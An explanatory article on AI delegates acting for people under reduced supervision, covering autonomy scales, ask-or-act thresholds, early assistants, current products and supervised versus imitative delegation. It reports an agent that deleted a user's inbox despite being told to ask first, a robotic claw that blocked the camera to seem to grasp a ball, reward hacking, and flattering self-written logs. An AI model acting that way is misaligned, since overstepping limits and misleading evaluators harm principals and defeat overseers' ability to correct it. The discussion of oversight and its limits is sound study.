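# AI delegates that act for a person with little supervision, from answering email on vacation to standing in for a declining mind

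## What an AI delegate is, and how supervision is reduced by degrees

An AI delegate is an AI system that decides and acts in one person's name. It answers that person's messages, moves their appointments and deals with their bills, and as they check it less, it makes more decisions they never see. When a chatbot only suggests a reply, somebody still has to send it, but a delegate sends the reply itself, and it reaches the other party as the person's own word. Several companies now offer delegates to office workers who go on vacation. The same technology could in principle act for someone with dementia, who would gradually lose the ability to correct its mistakes, as a vacationer can after coming home.

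The *principal*, a term from law and economics, is the person for whom a delegate acts. The principal gives the delegate a *scope*, meaning a set of tasks and decisions, interpreted in context. Someone who tells a delegate to sort out Thursday's meeting has authorized it to choose a new time, and probably to apologize for the change, but not to decide whether to keep the client. AI Engineer's *Personal agents*, an overview of the field, distinguishes scope from preferences and technical access, which are easily mistaken for it. A delegate may have a record of its principal's preference for afternoon meetings and still lack permission to send an invitation. Similarly, connecting a mailbox lets software read and send email but doesn't establish which messages the principal wants it to send.

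*Supervision* means that a person checks, corrects or stops the delegate, before or after it acts. *Autonomy* is how much the delegate does without a person's approval, which is distinct from its capability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a decision that developers make. Developers can make a highly capable system consult the user before each action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also distinguish autonomy from the range of things a system can do. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator may work through thousands of sums in the background without supervision.

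In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) use the word differently. They describe autonomy as a capacity to operate without outside guidance, which makes it one more ability to measure, and they found no accepted definition even of "agent". The first usage is more helpful for delegates, because a principal who asks "should I let it answer my clients?" already knows roughly what the software can do and is deciding how much of it to permit.

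### Five steps in one inbox

Take a single inbox. This morning it holds a client's request to move Thursday's meeting and a supplier's contract that awaits an answer.

At the first step, the delegate drafts a reply to each email, and the principal reads, edits and sends it. If the delegate makes a mistake, the principal can fix it before the reply goes out. Each approval or correction adds to the delegate's *track record*, its results on actions that a person has reviewed.

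At the second step, the delegate sends routine replies without approval. It can reschedule a meeting, for example, but leaves a reply about a contract as a draft for the principal to review. The delegate therefore also decides which messages are routine. A client's third request in a month to postpone may be the first sign that the client is leaving. If the delegate treats the request as routine scheduling, the principal may miss that sign, even if the reply is faultless.

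Supervision is reduced further when the principal goes away for two weeks and reviews the delegate's actions only on return, instead of approving them beforehand. An error on the second day can then spread for twelve days, as other people act on what the delegate told them and later replies build on earlier ones. The principal can repair much of this with a few phone calls, but an accepted contract is harder to undo.

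At the fourth step, the delegation has no end date. The delegate handles everything it considers routine and refers only the exceptions to the principal. After the vacation, the principal had the whole log to read. Now the delegate decides what they see, so they will miss any mistake it doesn't recognise as unusual unless they regularly read a sample of the rest.

At the last step, the delegate acts for someone who can no longer review what it does. The software may do exactly what it did the month before, but the person can no longer notice when it does something they would never have agreed to, and overrule it. This loss is seldom all-or-nothing, because *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, can be present for one decision and absent for another. Someone who can no longer follow a supplier's contract may still be the best judge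 of who should visit on Sunday.

Scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea machines. It adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues propose, each named for the user's role. An operator directs everything. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies preferences and feedback while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when a specified kind of risky action needs approval. An observer can only monitor the agent.

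The email example fits this scale imperfectly. A principal who approves every draft is closest to the operator, even though the level named "approver" is three levels higher. The second and fourth steps both make the principal an approver, but differ in how many matters need approval. During the two-week vacation, the principal is an observer who sees the delegate's actions late. The fifth step has no place on the scale, since even the top level assumes a user who can watch. The scale also defines the user as whoever, human or AI, makes the initial request. A daughter who sets up a delegate for her father is therefore its user, while he remains the principal, and her satisfaction is weak evidence that the delegate does what he would want.

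### When to ask and when to act

Within its scope, a delegate needs some way to decide message by message whether to go ahead. A simple rule covers a surprising amount. Let *p* be the chance that the delegate's choice is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking the principal. Acting alone carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking costs *c* for certain and, if the principal always gives the right answer, nothing further. So the delegate should act alone when

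(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a question costs the principal $2 in time and interruption. If moving a meeting wrongly costs perhaps $20 in apologies and rearrangement, the delegate should move it without asking only if *p*, its probability of being right, is above 0.90. If accepting the wrong contract costs $20,000, *p* must be above 0.9999, which means fewer than one error in ten thousand. Even a delegate that judged 99.9% of contracts correctly should ask, because its expected loss on each would be $20, ten times the cost of a question.

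The bar for acting without asking depends on the ratio of *c* to *L*, not on how clever the delegate is. A delegate that judges meetings and contracts equally well should still act on meetings and ask about contracts, so a single autonomy setting for a whole inbox is too crude.

The reasoning goes back to Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which he published in 1999 at Microsoft Research. He compared acting with not acting when software is unsure whether the user has a given goal, *G*. With *u* for the value of an outcome, *A* for the action and ¬ for "not", the two expected values are

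acting: *p*·*u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(*A*, ¬*G*)

not acting: *p*·*u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

These are two straight lines when plotted against *p*, and they cross at a threshold that Horvitz calls *p*\*. The software should act when *p* is above *p*\*, which equals the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. The ask-or-act rule is the special case in which the alternative to acting is asking a question. Compared with asking, a right action saves *c* and a wrong one loses *L* − *c*, so the threshold is (*L* − *c*)/*L*, or 1 − *c*/*L* as before.

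The delegate supplies *p* itself, so the rule protects people only if the delegate has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a delegate puts its confidence at 0.95 but is right 85% of the time, it will move meetings at an expected loss of $3 to avoid a question that costs $2. For a task with many steps, *p* should be the delegate's confidence that it will get the whole task right, which can be much lower than its confidence in any single step. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied engineer at OpenAI, on a system that gets 95% of single steps right but becomes chaotic over twenty. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing all twenty steps correctly is 0.95^20, or about 0.36.

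AI Engineer states that a calculation of expected usefulness may choose only among actions the principal has already permitted, even when a deadline is pressing.

When the principal is on a mountain without a signal, *c* is the cost of the delay instead of two dollars' worth of attention, and this can move the bar a long way in either direction. If a magazine renewal can wait a fortnight at no cost, *c* is near zero, and the delegate should leave it alone even if it is nearly certain. If the supplier's offer lapses on Friday and losing it would cost $2,000, the bar for accepting falls from 0.9999 to 0.90. If the client's meeting is tomorrow and silence would do the same $20 of damage as a wrong answer, the bar falls to zero and any guess will do. In the last two cases the bar falls because silence does more harm, even though the delegate's judgment is no better, which is a reason to settle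 before departure what it may do under time pressure.

Keeping a decision open until the person can make it is often better than guessing or simply waiting. A delegate can tell the supplier that an answer will come on the 14th. AI Engineer gives the example of a room booking that expires in 15 minutes when the person's next scheduled review is 75 minutes away. If the person has allowed it, the assistant takes one free 120-minute extension, so the decision is still open at the review.

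The rule also assumes that the principal's answer is right, and mental decline weakens that assumption. Let *q* be the chance that the answer is right. Asking now carries an expected loss of *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*, so the delegate should act alone when (*q* − *p*)*L* < *c*. With a lucid principal, *q* is close to 1 and the rule is effectively unchanged. As *q* falls towards *p*, the left side shrinks to zero, and a delegate that is right 95% of the time would sign $20,000 contracts without asking anybody. Within the rule's assumptions this is correct, because a confused principal's answer is worth no more than the delegate's guess. But the rule leaves out the option of asking a *surrogate*, a person who decides for someone who lacks capacity. It also assumes that somebody can say what the right choice was. The principal's verdicts determine *p* while they are well, but once they can no longer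 give them, *p* is an estimate that nobody can check against the principal's own judgment.

### From learning assistants to agents that never log off

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described two thresholds for an email program. Maes and Kozierok built the program, a mail clerk, at the MIT Media Laboratory, along with a calendar manager. They modelled both on a personal assistant who starts out ignorant and learns the job. The mail clerk stored each action the user took on a message, along with features of the message such as the sender, the copy list and the words in the subject line. When a new message arrived, it found the few most similar stored cases, giving more weight to features that had predicted the user's behaviour before, and chose the action those cases best supported.

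The agent also computed a confidence score, which rose when the closest cases agreed with one another and fell when the agent had little experience. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested its action. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without approval and recorded the action in a log that the user could read later. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and the authors expected them to demand more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. Users thus applied the ask-or-act rule by hand, building their own sense of *L* into the thresholds. The score was based on distances between cases and was not a probability, so a threshold of 0.9 did not mean the agent would be right nine times in ten.

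Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven came to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. This pattern makes a do-it threshold safe to use. But the users were simulated. Tests on real people were only beginning, and Maes and Kozierok expected human inconsistency to slow the learning. They thought slow learning also had a benefit, because it gave users time to learn how the agent made decisions, whereas an agent that was fully autonomous from the start would leave them with no feeling of control.

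*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes Calendar Apprentice, a Carnegie Mellon program that suggested entries for the fields of an appointment and learned from the user's corrections. In an example that AI Engineer retells, the program proposed a 60-minute meeting and the user cut it to 30. The program learned from the change, although one correction cannot show whether the user wanted a new default or just a short meeting that day. The paper reports about five user-years of experience, spread over a handful of people.

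Horvitz used his thresholds in LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something after opening a given email. Depending on that probability and how bad each kind of mistake would be, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. When it could not identify a day, it showed the whole week, on the principle of doing less but doing it correctly. Even when it acted, it only put a form on the screen for the user to edit and save, so *L* was a few seconds of annoyance, small enough for LookOut to act on a guess.

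After that, *L* mostly rose. AI Engineer traces the development through CALO to Siri. CALO was a five-year research programme that the US defence agency DARPA funded from 2003 to build an office assistant. Siri grew partly out of that work and reached the iPhone in October 2011. In February 2026 Google announced a limited preview of Gemini on Android that carries out errands in the background, at first ordering food, groceries and rides. Users can watch it work, take over or stop it. In August Google described letting users hand over scheduled work that may run for days or weeks.

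Products for absent users also arrived this year, and most of what is known about them comes from the companies that sell them. In February, Read AI (2026) launched a "Digital Twin" that people add to an email thread by copying in its address. The company markets it for vacations and medical leave. It says the twin preserves half of the productivity usually lost to absences and saves $6,000 per employee a year, but its announcement cites no study for either figure. The twin arranges meetings by itself. For any other question, it drafts an answer and checks privately with the user before replying. In the company's out-of-office example, a colleague asks what turnaround time Kay promised a client, and Kay has to approve the twin's draft answer. This is the second step of the inbox, with the principal still on call. The need for approval is hard to reconcile with the promise that employees can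 "fully disconnect", and it is a bigger problem during medical leave, when the user may be unable to approve anything.

Yutori, a startup whose founders came from Meta, goes further with Delegate. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yutori launches Delegate to turn AI agents into proactive web workers* (2026), Delegate sorts a user's jumbled list of chores and works on them in the background. With a companion app on the user's computer, it can log into sites and buy tickets. The user can restrict it to planning until they give permission to act, allow a limited set of actions, or allow a wider range. This setting changes how much autonomy Delegate has without changing its capability.

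OpenClaw is an agent that people run around the clock on their own machines, and its reputation comes more from its users than from any vendor. Goldman cites the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who wrote that his agent had done eight hours of work while he slept, booking travel and drafting three project plans. She also cites a consultant whose agent arranged a dry-cleaning pickup, from first email to doorbell camera, but who still compared the technology to a toddler that needs overseeing, and a safety researcher at Meta whose agent deleted her inbox after she had told it to ask first. These accounts date from February, and the underlying models have improved since.

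Employers seem to be starting with more limited delegation. In CBS News' *Can an AI agent cover for you while you're at the beach?*, the consulting firm Korn Ferry says that some companies now use agents for basic correspondence and scheduling while staff are on vacation. Its head of AI strategy talks mostly about summaries and light email, where a mistake does little harm. Mark Beare of the security firm Malwarebytes is warier of giving an agent control in its owner's absence. He told CBS that "eventually these systems decay" if an agent does a job badly and no human is there to correct it.

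## First view: keep the delegate within the task it was given and go on evaluating it

Beare's worry about uncorrected agents is close to the main concern of the first of four views on how to extend a delegate's autonomy. On this view, a delegate may become very capable and make many decisions alone, as long as it does only what its principal asked for and people never stop evaluating it. Tallinn and Ngo (2022) call this *supervised delegation* in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues. They had in mind far more general systems than an email assistant, but most of their argument applies to one too.

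### Between a tool and an autonomous system

A tool, such as a search engine, performs specific tasks through an interface designed for them. Tallinn and Ngo doubt that highly general AI will fit this pattern. No fixed set of buttons could cover everything such a system can do, so people will instruct it in ordinary language. A task like running a company also involves too many decisions to specify in advance.

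At the other extreme is a system that acquires goals in training and then pursues them indefinitely, whether or not anyone can veto what it does. Competition pushes developers toward such systems, because a system that never waits for a human decision is faster than one that does. High-frequency trading already shows this effect on a small scale. Tallinn and Ngo don't accept that competition makes full autonomy inevitable, and they propose delegation as the alternative. Their delegate can infer what its principal believes and wants, and can make and carry out decisions without step-by-step approval. But it has no lasting goals beyond the tasks people give it, and it does nothing when it has no task.

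They define an aligned delegate as one that "tries to do only what that human intends it to do", and they interpret the human's intentions within the delegated scope. The word "tries" follows the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who uses alignment to describe what a system is aiming at, whether or not it succeeds. A delegate that moves Thursday's meeting to a public holiday because it misread the calendar is incompetent but aligned. If it picks a good time but also cancels a lunch it considers a waste of its principal's time, it is misaligned, even if it is right about the lunch.

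The choice of "intends" is more contentious. An AI system could instead serve a person's interests, or the preferences they would have if fully informed. Tallinn and Ngo object that the person would then no longer be the authority on what the system should do. A delegate that served its principal's "real" interests might conclude that it understood those interests better than the principal did, and so withhold information or disobey. They therefore propose a *principle of deference*, which says that designers should be wary of building AI systems that do things their principals have explicitly told them not to do.

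The principle applies fully only to instructions not to act. A delegate told "Don't email the client until I'm back" must wait, even if it is sure that silence will lose the client. An instruction to act is less binding, since Tallinn and Ngo think an aligned system should sometimes refuse, particularly when the act is illegal or unethical. For example, a delegate could refuse to tell the client that goods have shipped when they haven't.

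Developers have a related reason for restraint. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which discusses the company's published rules for its models, says that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, the company would be in the position of judging morality very broadly.

### From a principal's corrections to training data

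A developer has to train such a delegate, and Tallinn and Ngo concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour whatever earns more. One danger is that the reward doesn't capture what people want. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but learned to drive in circles collecting points. Similarly, a delegate rewarded for an empty inbox could archive everything.

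Developers can replace the formula with human judgment. People rate what the system did, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and the system trains on those predictions. Researchers have used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate.

Even with the right reward, a system may learn a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. Tallinn and Ngo imagine a virtual world full of incapacitating traps, where a system is rewarded for following instructions. It will learn to avoid the traps, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it avoids them to finish its tasks or because survival has become a goal in itself. They suggest telling it to walk into some traps and rewarding it for obeying. Similarly, a delegate's training would need to include instructions to leave messages unanswered,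 so that replying doesn't become a goal in itself.

Training can take billions of steps, so developers can't anticipate all such cases or pay enough people to rate them. Tallinn and Ngo propose that users provide the missing feedback. After the delegate works through the inbox, the user reviews some of the results and marks where it misunderstood an intention, left something out, or acted without instruction. The developer uses these marks to train the next version, which goes back to the same users, and the cycle continues for as long as the product exists.

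Principals need to mark only a small share of their delegates' actions. If each delegate takes 100 actions a day and its principal marks one in fifty, 100,000 principals supply 200,000 judgments a day, all about tasks people actually delegate. Tallinn and Ngo expect these marks to be more informative than clicks or likes, which people give for many reasons besides approval.

They also want developers to penalise acts that were helpful but outside the task. Suppose a principal has delegated only scheduling, and the delegate notices a supplier overcharging, demands a refund and recovers $900. They think the delegate should still get a bad mark, even though the principal is delighted.

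The best argument for this is that the principal knows in seconds whether they asked the delegate to write to suppliers, but would have to see how the supplier treats them over the next year to know whether the letter was a good idea. Rewarding the delegate for the refund would also strengthen a general tendency to act without being asked, and the next unrequested letter might end a relationship that the principal valued. Tallinn and Ngo see the penalty as a way to counter the pressures that push trained systems towards greater autonomy, and they expect a clear boundary to be easier to train than a vague one.

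Critch and Krueger report one finding that supports this view. In experiments by Milli and Dragan, robots that interpreted a person's actions literally did better than robots that assumed the person was trying to teach them, even when the person was. The support is modest, because interpreting a demonstration is a much narrower problem than running somebody's affairs. Critch and Krueger also explain why literal obedience isn't enough. A chief executive who asks an employee to raise profits hopes the employee won't hack a competitor's bank account, and she could never list everything else she hopes the employee won't do.

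Tallinn and Ngo agree that a delegate must use context to work out what its instructions imply. But this leaves the boundary of the task less clear than their argument for penalties requires. If the principal had said "deal with my suppliers" instead of delegating only scheduling, sensible people would disagree about whether a demand for a refund was in scope, and some of the marks would contradict one another.

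### When people can no longer judge the work

Tallinn and Ngo don't expect human evaluation to be enough in the long run, because people find it harder to tell good decisions from bad ones as systems become more capable. Chess and Go experts already struggle to distinguish a machine's blunders from its brilliant moves. Someone who comes home to a forty-message negotiation may also struggle to tell whether conceding on the delivery date was a mistake or saved the deal.

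The other difficulty is that training can reward a system for influencing its evaluator. In one experiment that Tallinn and Ngo describe, a person rewarded a robotic claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who traces the problem to reinforcement learning theory, which treats reward as a signal from outside the system's environment. But the person who gives the reward is part of that environment, so the system can change them.

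A delegate that logs its own work is in a similar position to the claw. If principals rate logs higher when they open with successes and mention problems only briefly, training will produce more such logs, even though nobody set out to build a deceptive system. Training would still reward any manipulation that people miss, even if they punish what they notice.

Tallinn and Ngo propose using AI in the supervision itself. Reward models, which extend a small number of human judgments to a very large number of actions, are the most developed option. But they need fresh judgments. When people stopped providing them in early experiments, the systems being trained eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward model still scored highly. A delegate whose model stays fixed for a fortnight wouldn't drift in quite this way, but it could still receive a kind of message that nobody had rated.

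Researchers use interpretability tools to examine a system's internal workings and try to explain how it reaches its decisions. These tools could in principle let developers penalise a bad motive even when the behaviour looks faultless. In 2022, Tallinn and Ngo judged that existing techniques were far from able to detect deception in a sophisticated model.

Their most ambitious proposal is that AI systems supervise other AI systems. In Debate, a technique devised by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, two systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides which was more persuasive. One might argue that the concession on delivery served the principal, and the other that it was unnecessary because the supplier would never have insisted on it. Only one system can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's weak arguments. This works only if the debaters can find the flaw in a deceptive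 argument and the judge can tell when an accusation is fair. Tallinn and Ngo call this kind of supervision speculative.

They also want developers to share records of failures. Only a tiny fraction of the data from self-driving cars covers crashes or moments when a person had to take over. Companies could share that fraction, which matters most for safety, without losing most of their competitive advantage. The equivalent for delegates would be a shared record of actions that principals had marked as out of scope. It would be harder to create because it would contain private correspondence, some of it from people who never agreed to deal with a delegate.

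### What the principal has to be able to do

Critch and Krueger describe delegation to an AI system in terms of three human abilities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how the system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is the ability to convey to it what it should do. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed. They compare this to Alice, a chief executive, delegating to Bob, her employee. Alice needs a rough idea of what Bob can do and a way to make him understand what she wants. If he begins to behave erratically, she can revoke his computer access or fire him.

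A person can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. A vacationer still understands the delegate and has already instructed it, but can't control it until they next have a signal. Someone with dementia may keep giving instructions after they can no longer predict how the delegate will act on them. Healthy people could also lose some comprehension if they hand over so much that their own skills fade.

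Switching a delegate off is a crude form of control, because stopping it halfway through rearranging a conference can leave six people waiting for answers. Critch and Krueger therefore think of a shutdown as a handoff that should leave the next person able to carry on safely. They cite Electric Elves, a system that arranged meetings and ordered meals for researchers at the University of Southern California over six months. Before handing over a decision, it took into account whether the person would decide better than it would, how likely they were to answer by a given time, how much harm a delay would do, and whether changing the arrangement would help. This extends the ask-or-act rule by allowing for the possibility that nobody answers.

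### When the delegate passes work on

A delegate that books a trip may hand part of the job to another company's system, which may hand part of it to a third. Tallinn and Ngo say little about such chains. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, propose a framework for them in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. The paper describes what supervision might need, but it includes no experiments and so doesn't show that the design would work.

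Tomašev and colleagues distinguish checking an outcome from monitoring the process that led to it. A principal can confirm that the hotel room exists, or can look at how the delegate chose it and what it spent along the way. Process monitoring takes more work, so they reserve it for tasks that are long, critical, or sensitive to how someone carries them out. It can also mislead a principal with a sensible explanation, because the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match the computation that produced its decision.

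Monitoring also becomes indirect when agents pass work to other agents. If the principal's delegate asks a travel company's agent to arrange the trip, and that agent passes the hotel booking to a booking agent, the delegate may have no contract with the booking agent and no way to watch it. Under the proposal, the travel agent checks the booking agent's work and sends back a signed report. The delegate checks the travel agent's own work and the report, and relies on an outside body to certify that the travel agent is competent to check others.

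Responsibility passes up the same chain. If the booking agent reserves the wrong week, the travel agent is still responsible to the delegate for the error, though it can seek compensation from the booking agent. Permissions narrow as they pass down the chain, so the booking agent might receive the dates and a spending limit, but no access to the mailbox.

In a long chain of agents, what the last agent does may bear little relation to the principal's original intention. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks," points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal to renew its authority. If the principal is on a mountain and can't be reached, stopping could mean losing a hotel booking, so a delegate meant for vacations would probably depend on companies willing to accept the liability.

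Under the framework, the delegating party should also divide a task until someone can verify each piece, and shouldn't hand over a piece before settling how to verify it. This suits bookings and payments but is less suited to an apology to a sister, which can be judged only by how she takes it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that highly subjective tasks usually need a person to specify what is wanted and give repeated feedback, which is work that somebody on vacation is trying to avoid.

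More checking can also fail, because a principal who gets too many requests for approval will start to approve them by habit. Tomašev and colleagues want routine work to proceed without interruption, and the principal to have to think carefully when the delegate is uncertain or meets something unexpected. This still depends on the delegate recognising the exceptions, which was the weak point of the fourth step in the inbox example.

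### Two weeks away

Suppose a principal leaves for two weeks after telling the delegate to look after client email and the calendar. On the fourth day, the airline emails that it has cancelled the flight home and will rebook passengers for free until midnight. The delegate could rebook through the link in the email, but under a strict interpretation of its scope it should not, and the principal may later have to pay $600 for a new ticket.

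A delegate kept within its task can probably still warn its principal. Critch and Krueger describe a law firm whose head, Alice, overlooks the last line of a long email, where a company she would love to represent asks whether she would take it on. Her assistant, Bob, leaves the decision to her but tells her to reread the email, and she does. Most people who hand over an inbox would consider such a warning part of the job, and it doesn't commit them to anything. If the principal has no phone signal, though, the warning arrives too late.

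Tallinn and Ngo reply that the limits are intended. They acknowledge that an aligned delegate will leave beneficial things undone when nobody asked for them, but they want a boundary well short of full autonomy so that developers don't go beyond it before anyone understands the risks. For a two-week absence, this seems reasonable. The principal can authorize travel changes up to $300 before leaving, and will probably remember to do so after losing $600. A missed opportunity of this kind is easy to find in the log and to fix with one sentence of instruction. A habit of exceeding instructions is harder to notice, because most of the results may be welcome.

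Emergencies are harder for this view to handle. Suppose a neighbour emails to say that water is running out from under the principal's front door. The principal never mentioned plumbing, but anyone would want the delegate to call a plumber. If the delegate keeps strictly to its task, the house continues to flood. Letting it do whatever the principal would obviously want avoids this, but then it is acting on a prediction of their wishes, and the limits of its task are only as clear as that prediction. A standing instruction for emergencies would help, although the delegate would still have to judge what counts as one.

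All of this assumes that the delegate keeps to its scope, but delegates don't always do so. One agent deleted a safety researcher's inbox after she had told it to ask first.

### A principal who no longer understands the instruction

A woman with dementia might tell her delegate to stop paying her home insurance because, she says, the company is robbing her. The principle of deference protects explicit instructions not to do something, so the delegate stops paying and the policy lapses. If she instead tells it to send $5,000 to a man who phoned claiming to be from her bank, the principle allows the delegate to refuse. But the grounds Tallinn and Ngo name for refusing are illegality and unethical conduct, and her request is merely unwise. They also say that an aligned delegate won't actively prevent its user from making a series of bad choices.

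Critch and Krueger illustrate deference with a doctor who is confident that a bedridden patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. She expects him to refuse, but the law requires her to ask for his consent, and she must accept his answer even if she is sure it is wrong. The case for deferring to him depends heavily on his being "otherwise alert", as he is in the example. If he couldn't understand the question, his refusal would carry less weight and the doctor would look for a surrogate.

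They also mention two possible rules for deference, which give different results here. The delegate could defer whenever the woman is more likely to be right than it is. It would then obey her less and less as her judgment declined, and only the delegate would decide how far it had declined. Or it could defer whenever she would later believe it should have. It would then keep obeying her for as long as she objected to being overruled, whether or not she understood what she had asked for.

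Evaluation also becomes less reliable. If she is confused and marks the insurance payment as a mistake, the system is trained on her error. A person who is easily reassured is also easier to influence, so a system that learns from her approval is rewarded more for a comforting report. Eventually she may stop giving marks.

There is still a good argument for deference here. A delegate with the power to overrule a confused principal needs a way to recognize confusion, and a lucid person who makes an unusual choice can look very much like a confused one. If the delegate gets this wrong, the person it has overruled will have trouble proving it. Strict deference keeps that power away from the software. But Critch and Krueger warn that too much deference could be catastrophic. Their example is a system that manages a city's electricity grid and shuts it down because one person said so. A household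 equivalent would be a delegate that let the heating contract lapse in January because its principal told it to.

Tallinn and Ngo's account allows a solution, although they don't develop it for this case. They treat alignment as a relation between a system and a particular principal, and regard the choice of principal as a political question that engineering cannot settle. Other people could therefore decide when the woman no longer has the capacity to make a particular decision, and transfer control of that part of the delegate's scope to a surrogate. She could also arrange the handoff herself while she is well. The delegate would then be following her earlier instruction when it refused to cancel the insurance, even though she was now telling it just as explicitly to cancel.

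## Second view: train the delegate to decide as its principal would

The cancelled flight and the flooded house caused trouble for supervised delegation because the principal's instructions didn't cover them. On the second view, the delegate should do what its principal would have done in such cases. It would learn how that person decides from years of their messages and answers, so it would rebook the flight before midnight and call a plumber even though nobody had thought to authorize either.

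In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) argues at length for such a delegate. He wants a language model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences, rather than a chatbot with the same helpful persona for everybody. His worry about deception comes partly from trying to call his great-aunt to ask if he could borrow her driveway. Her voicemail was always full, which her daughter said was deliberate. There were too many phone scams, and the great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle calls, so her daughter screened them all. Gwern expects AI-made deception to put healthy adults in the same position within a few years, and he wants software that can screen their messages for them.

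### Why shared values might make a delegate trustworthy

Whoever acts for you has interests of their own, which economists call the principal-agent problem. A travel agent on commission, for example, may book the more expensive hotel. Contracts and monitoring help, but both take the principal's time. Gwern would instead reduce the difference in interests by making the delegate want what its principal wants. The delegate would then have less reason to betray the principal, who could trust it with more as its errors became rarer. Gwern thinks this could take a delegate past 99% autonomy, though not to 100%, and he doesn't offer it as a solution to AI alignment in general.

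He argues that today's chatbots are a bad starting point. Developers train them on ratings pooled from many people, which pushes them towards an average that may suit nobody. He points to a study in which people disagreed about simple summaries as much as 35% of the time. The study took this as a reason to replace the human raters with a language model, without asking whose preferences were being modelled. Chatbots also often store only a few notes about their user, such as the city they live in.

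Gwern's argument is weakest where it moves from predicting a person's values to having them. He himself remarks that a chatbot may understand what its user wants without caring about it. Training on someone's email rewards a model for predicting what they would write next, and two systems can behave identically in training for different reasons, as in Tallinn and Ngo's example of the virtual traps. Gwern replies that a person, for practical purposes, *is* their personality, values and preferences, so they should trust a model that captures all of these as much as they trust themselves. His reply holds only if the model also captures them in situations its training never covered.

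Another problem with imitation is that much of what people want refers to themselves. This is harmless for most errands, because the delegate writes from its principal's account and "my savings" means hers. But when she wants to correct the delegate, retrain it or switch it off, it should not copy how she reacts to being overruled. She needs a delegate that shares her other values but accepts treatment from her that she would resent, and a developer would have to train that acceptance by some means other than copying her.

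A faithful copy would also do things that its principal never delegated. If it cancels a lunch because she would have cancelled it, it does well by Gwern's standard but badly by Tallinn and Ngo's. Gwern says the delegate should ask when it is unsure, but says little else about its scope.

### From an archive to a model that keeps learning

Training begins with whatever the principal has written, including emails, chat logs and past sessions with AI systems. Gwern planned to try this on himself first. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a prototype with fewer than 100 billion parameters. He had about a gigabyte of text for it, including more than a million of his chat messages and roughly ten million words from his website. He planned to hold back his recent comments and measure how well the model predicted them, but he gives no results.

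Gwern thinks that a model trained on a raw archive often memorizes a fact only in the form in which it appeared, and then fails to recall it when asked about it in a different way. A model that has read "my accountant is Anna Reyes" may be unable to say who Anna Reyes is. He also cites work on "negation neglect", in which models fail to learn negations from their training text. A delegate with this weakness might learn "don't email the client" as "email the client". He proposes having the model annotate the archive with summaries, explanations and a profile of the principal, and then retraining it on the annotated version.

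The delegate then has to keep learning. Most AI products stop changing once the developer releases them. A user's corrections go into the context window, the text a model can consult while it works, and disappear with it. Gwern mentions an agent that deleted its user's emails after the software condensed the context window and lost the instruction not to, which matches the case of the safety researcher's inbox. He would put corrections into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *dynamic evaluation*, an old technique he wants to revive, a model trains on new text as it arrives. New training can overwrite old skills, but he thinks large models mostly avoid this if the developer mixes in a little older data. He estimates that training on text costs at least three times as much as processing it, and says designers should plan for a system that costs over $1,000 a month.

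To know when to ask, the delegate needs an estimate of its own uncertainty, the *p* in the ask-or-act rule. Gwern would train several versions of the model and compare their decisions. If all of them would accept the supplier's terms, the delegate can be fairly confident, but if one would refuse, it has reason to ask. However, versions trained on the same archive can make the same mistakes. If the principal has never written about money within the family, every version may wrongly predict that he would lend his brother $5,000.

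Each version also predicts the principal's answer before it arrives. Gwern would periodically discard the version that predicts worst and train a replacement. The answer is trained into the delegate's weights, so the delegate shouldn't need to ask the same thing twice. He expects many questions at the start, falling to a few hard ones a day if the workload stays the same. He regards a delegate that never asks as badly calibrated, incompetent or worse.

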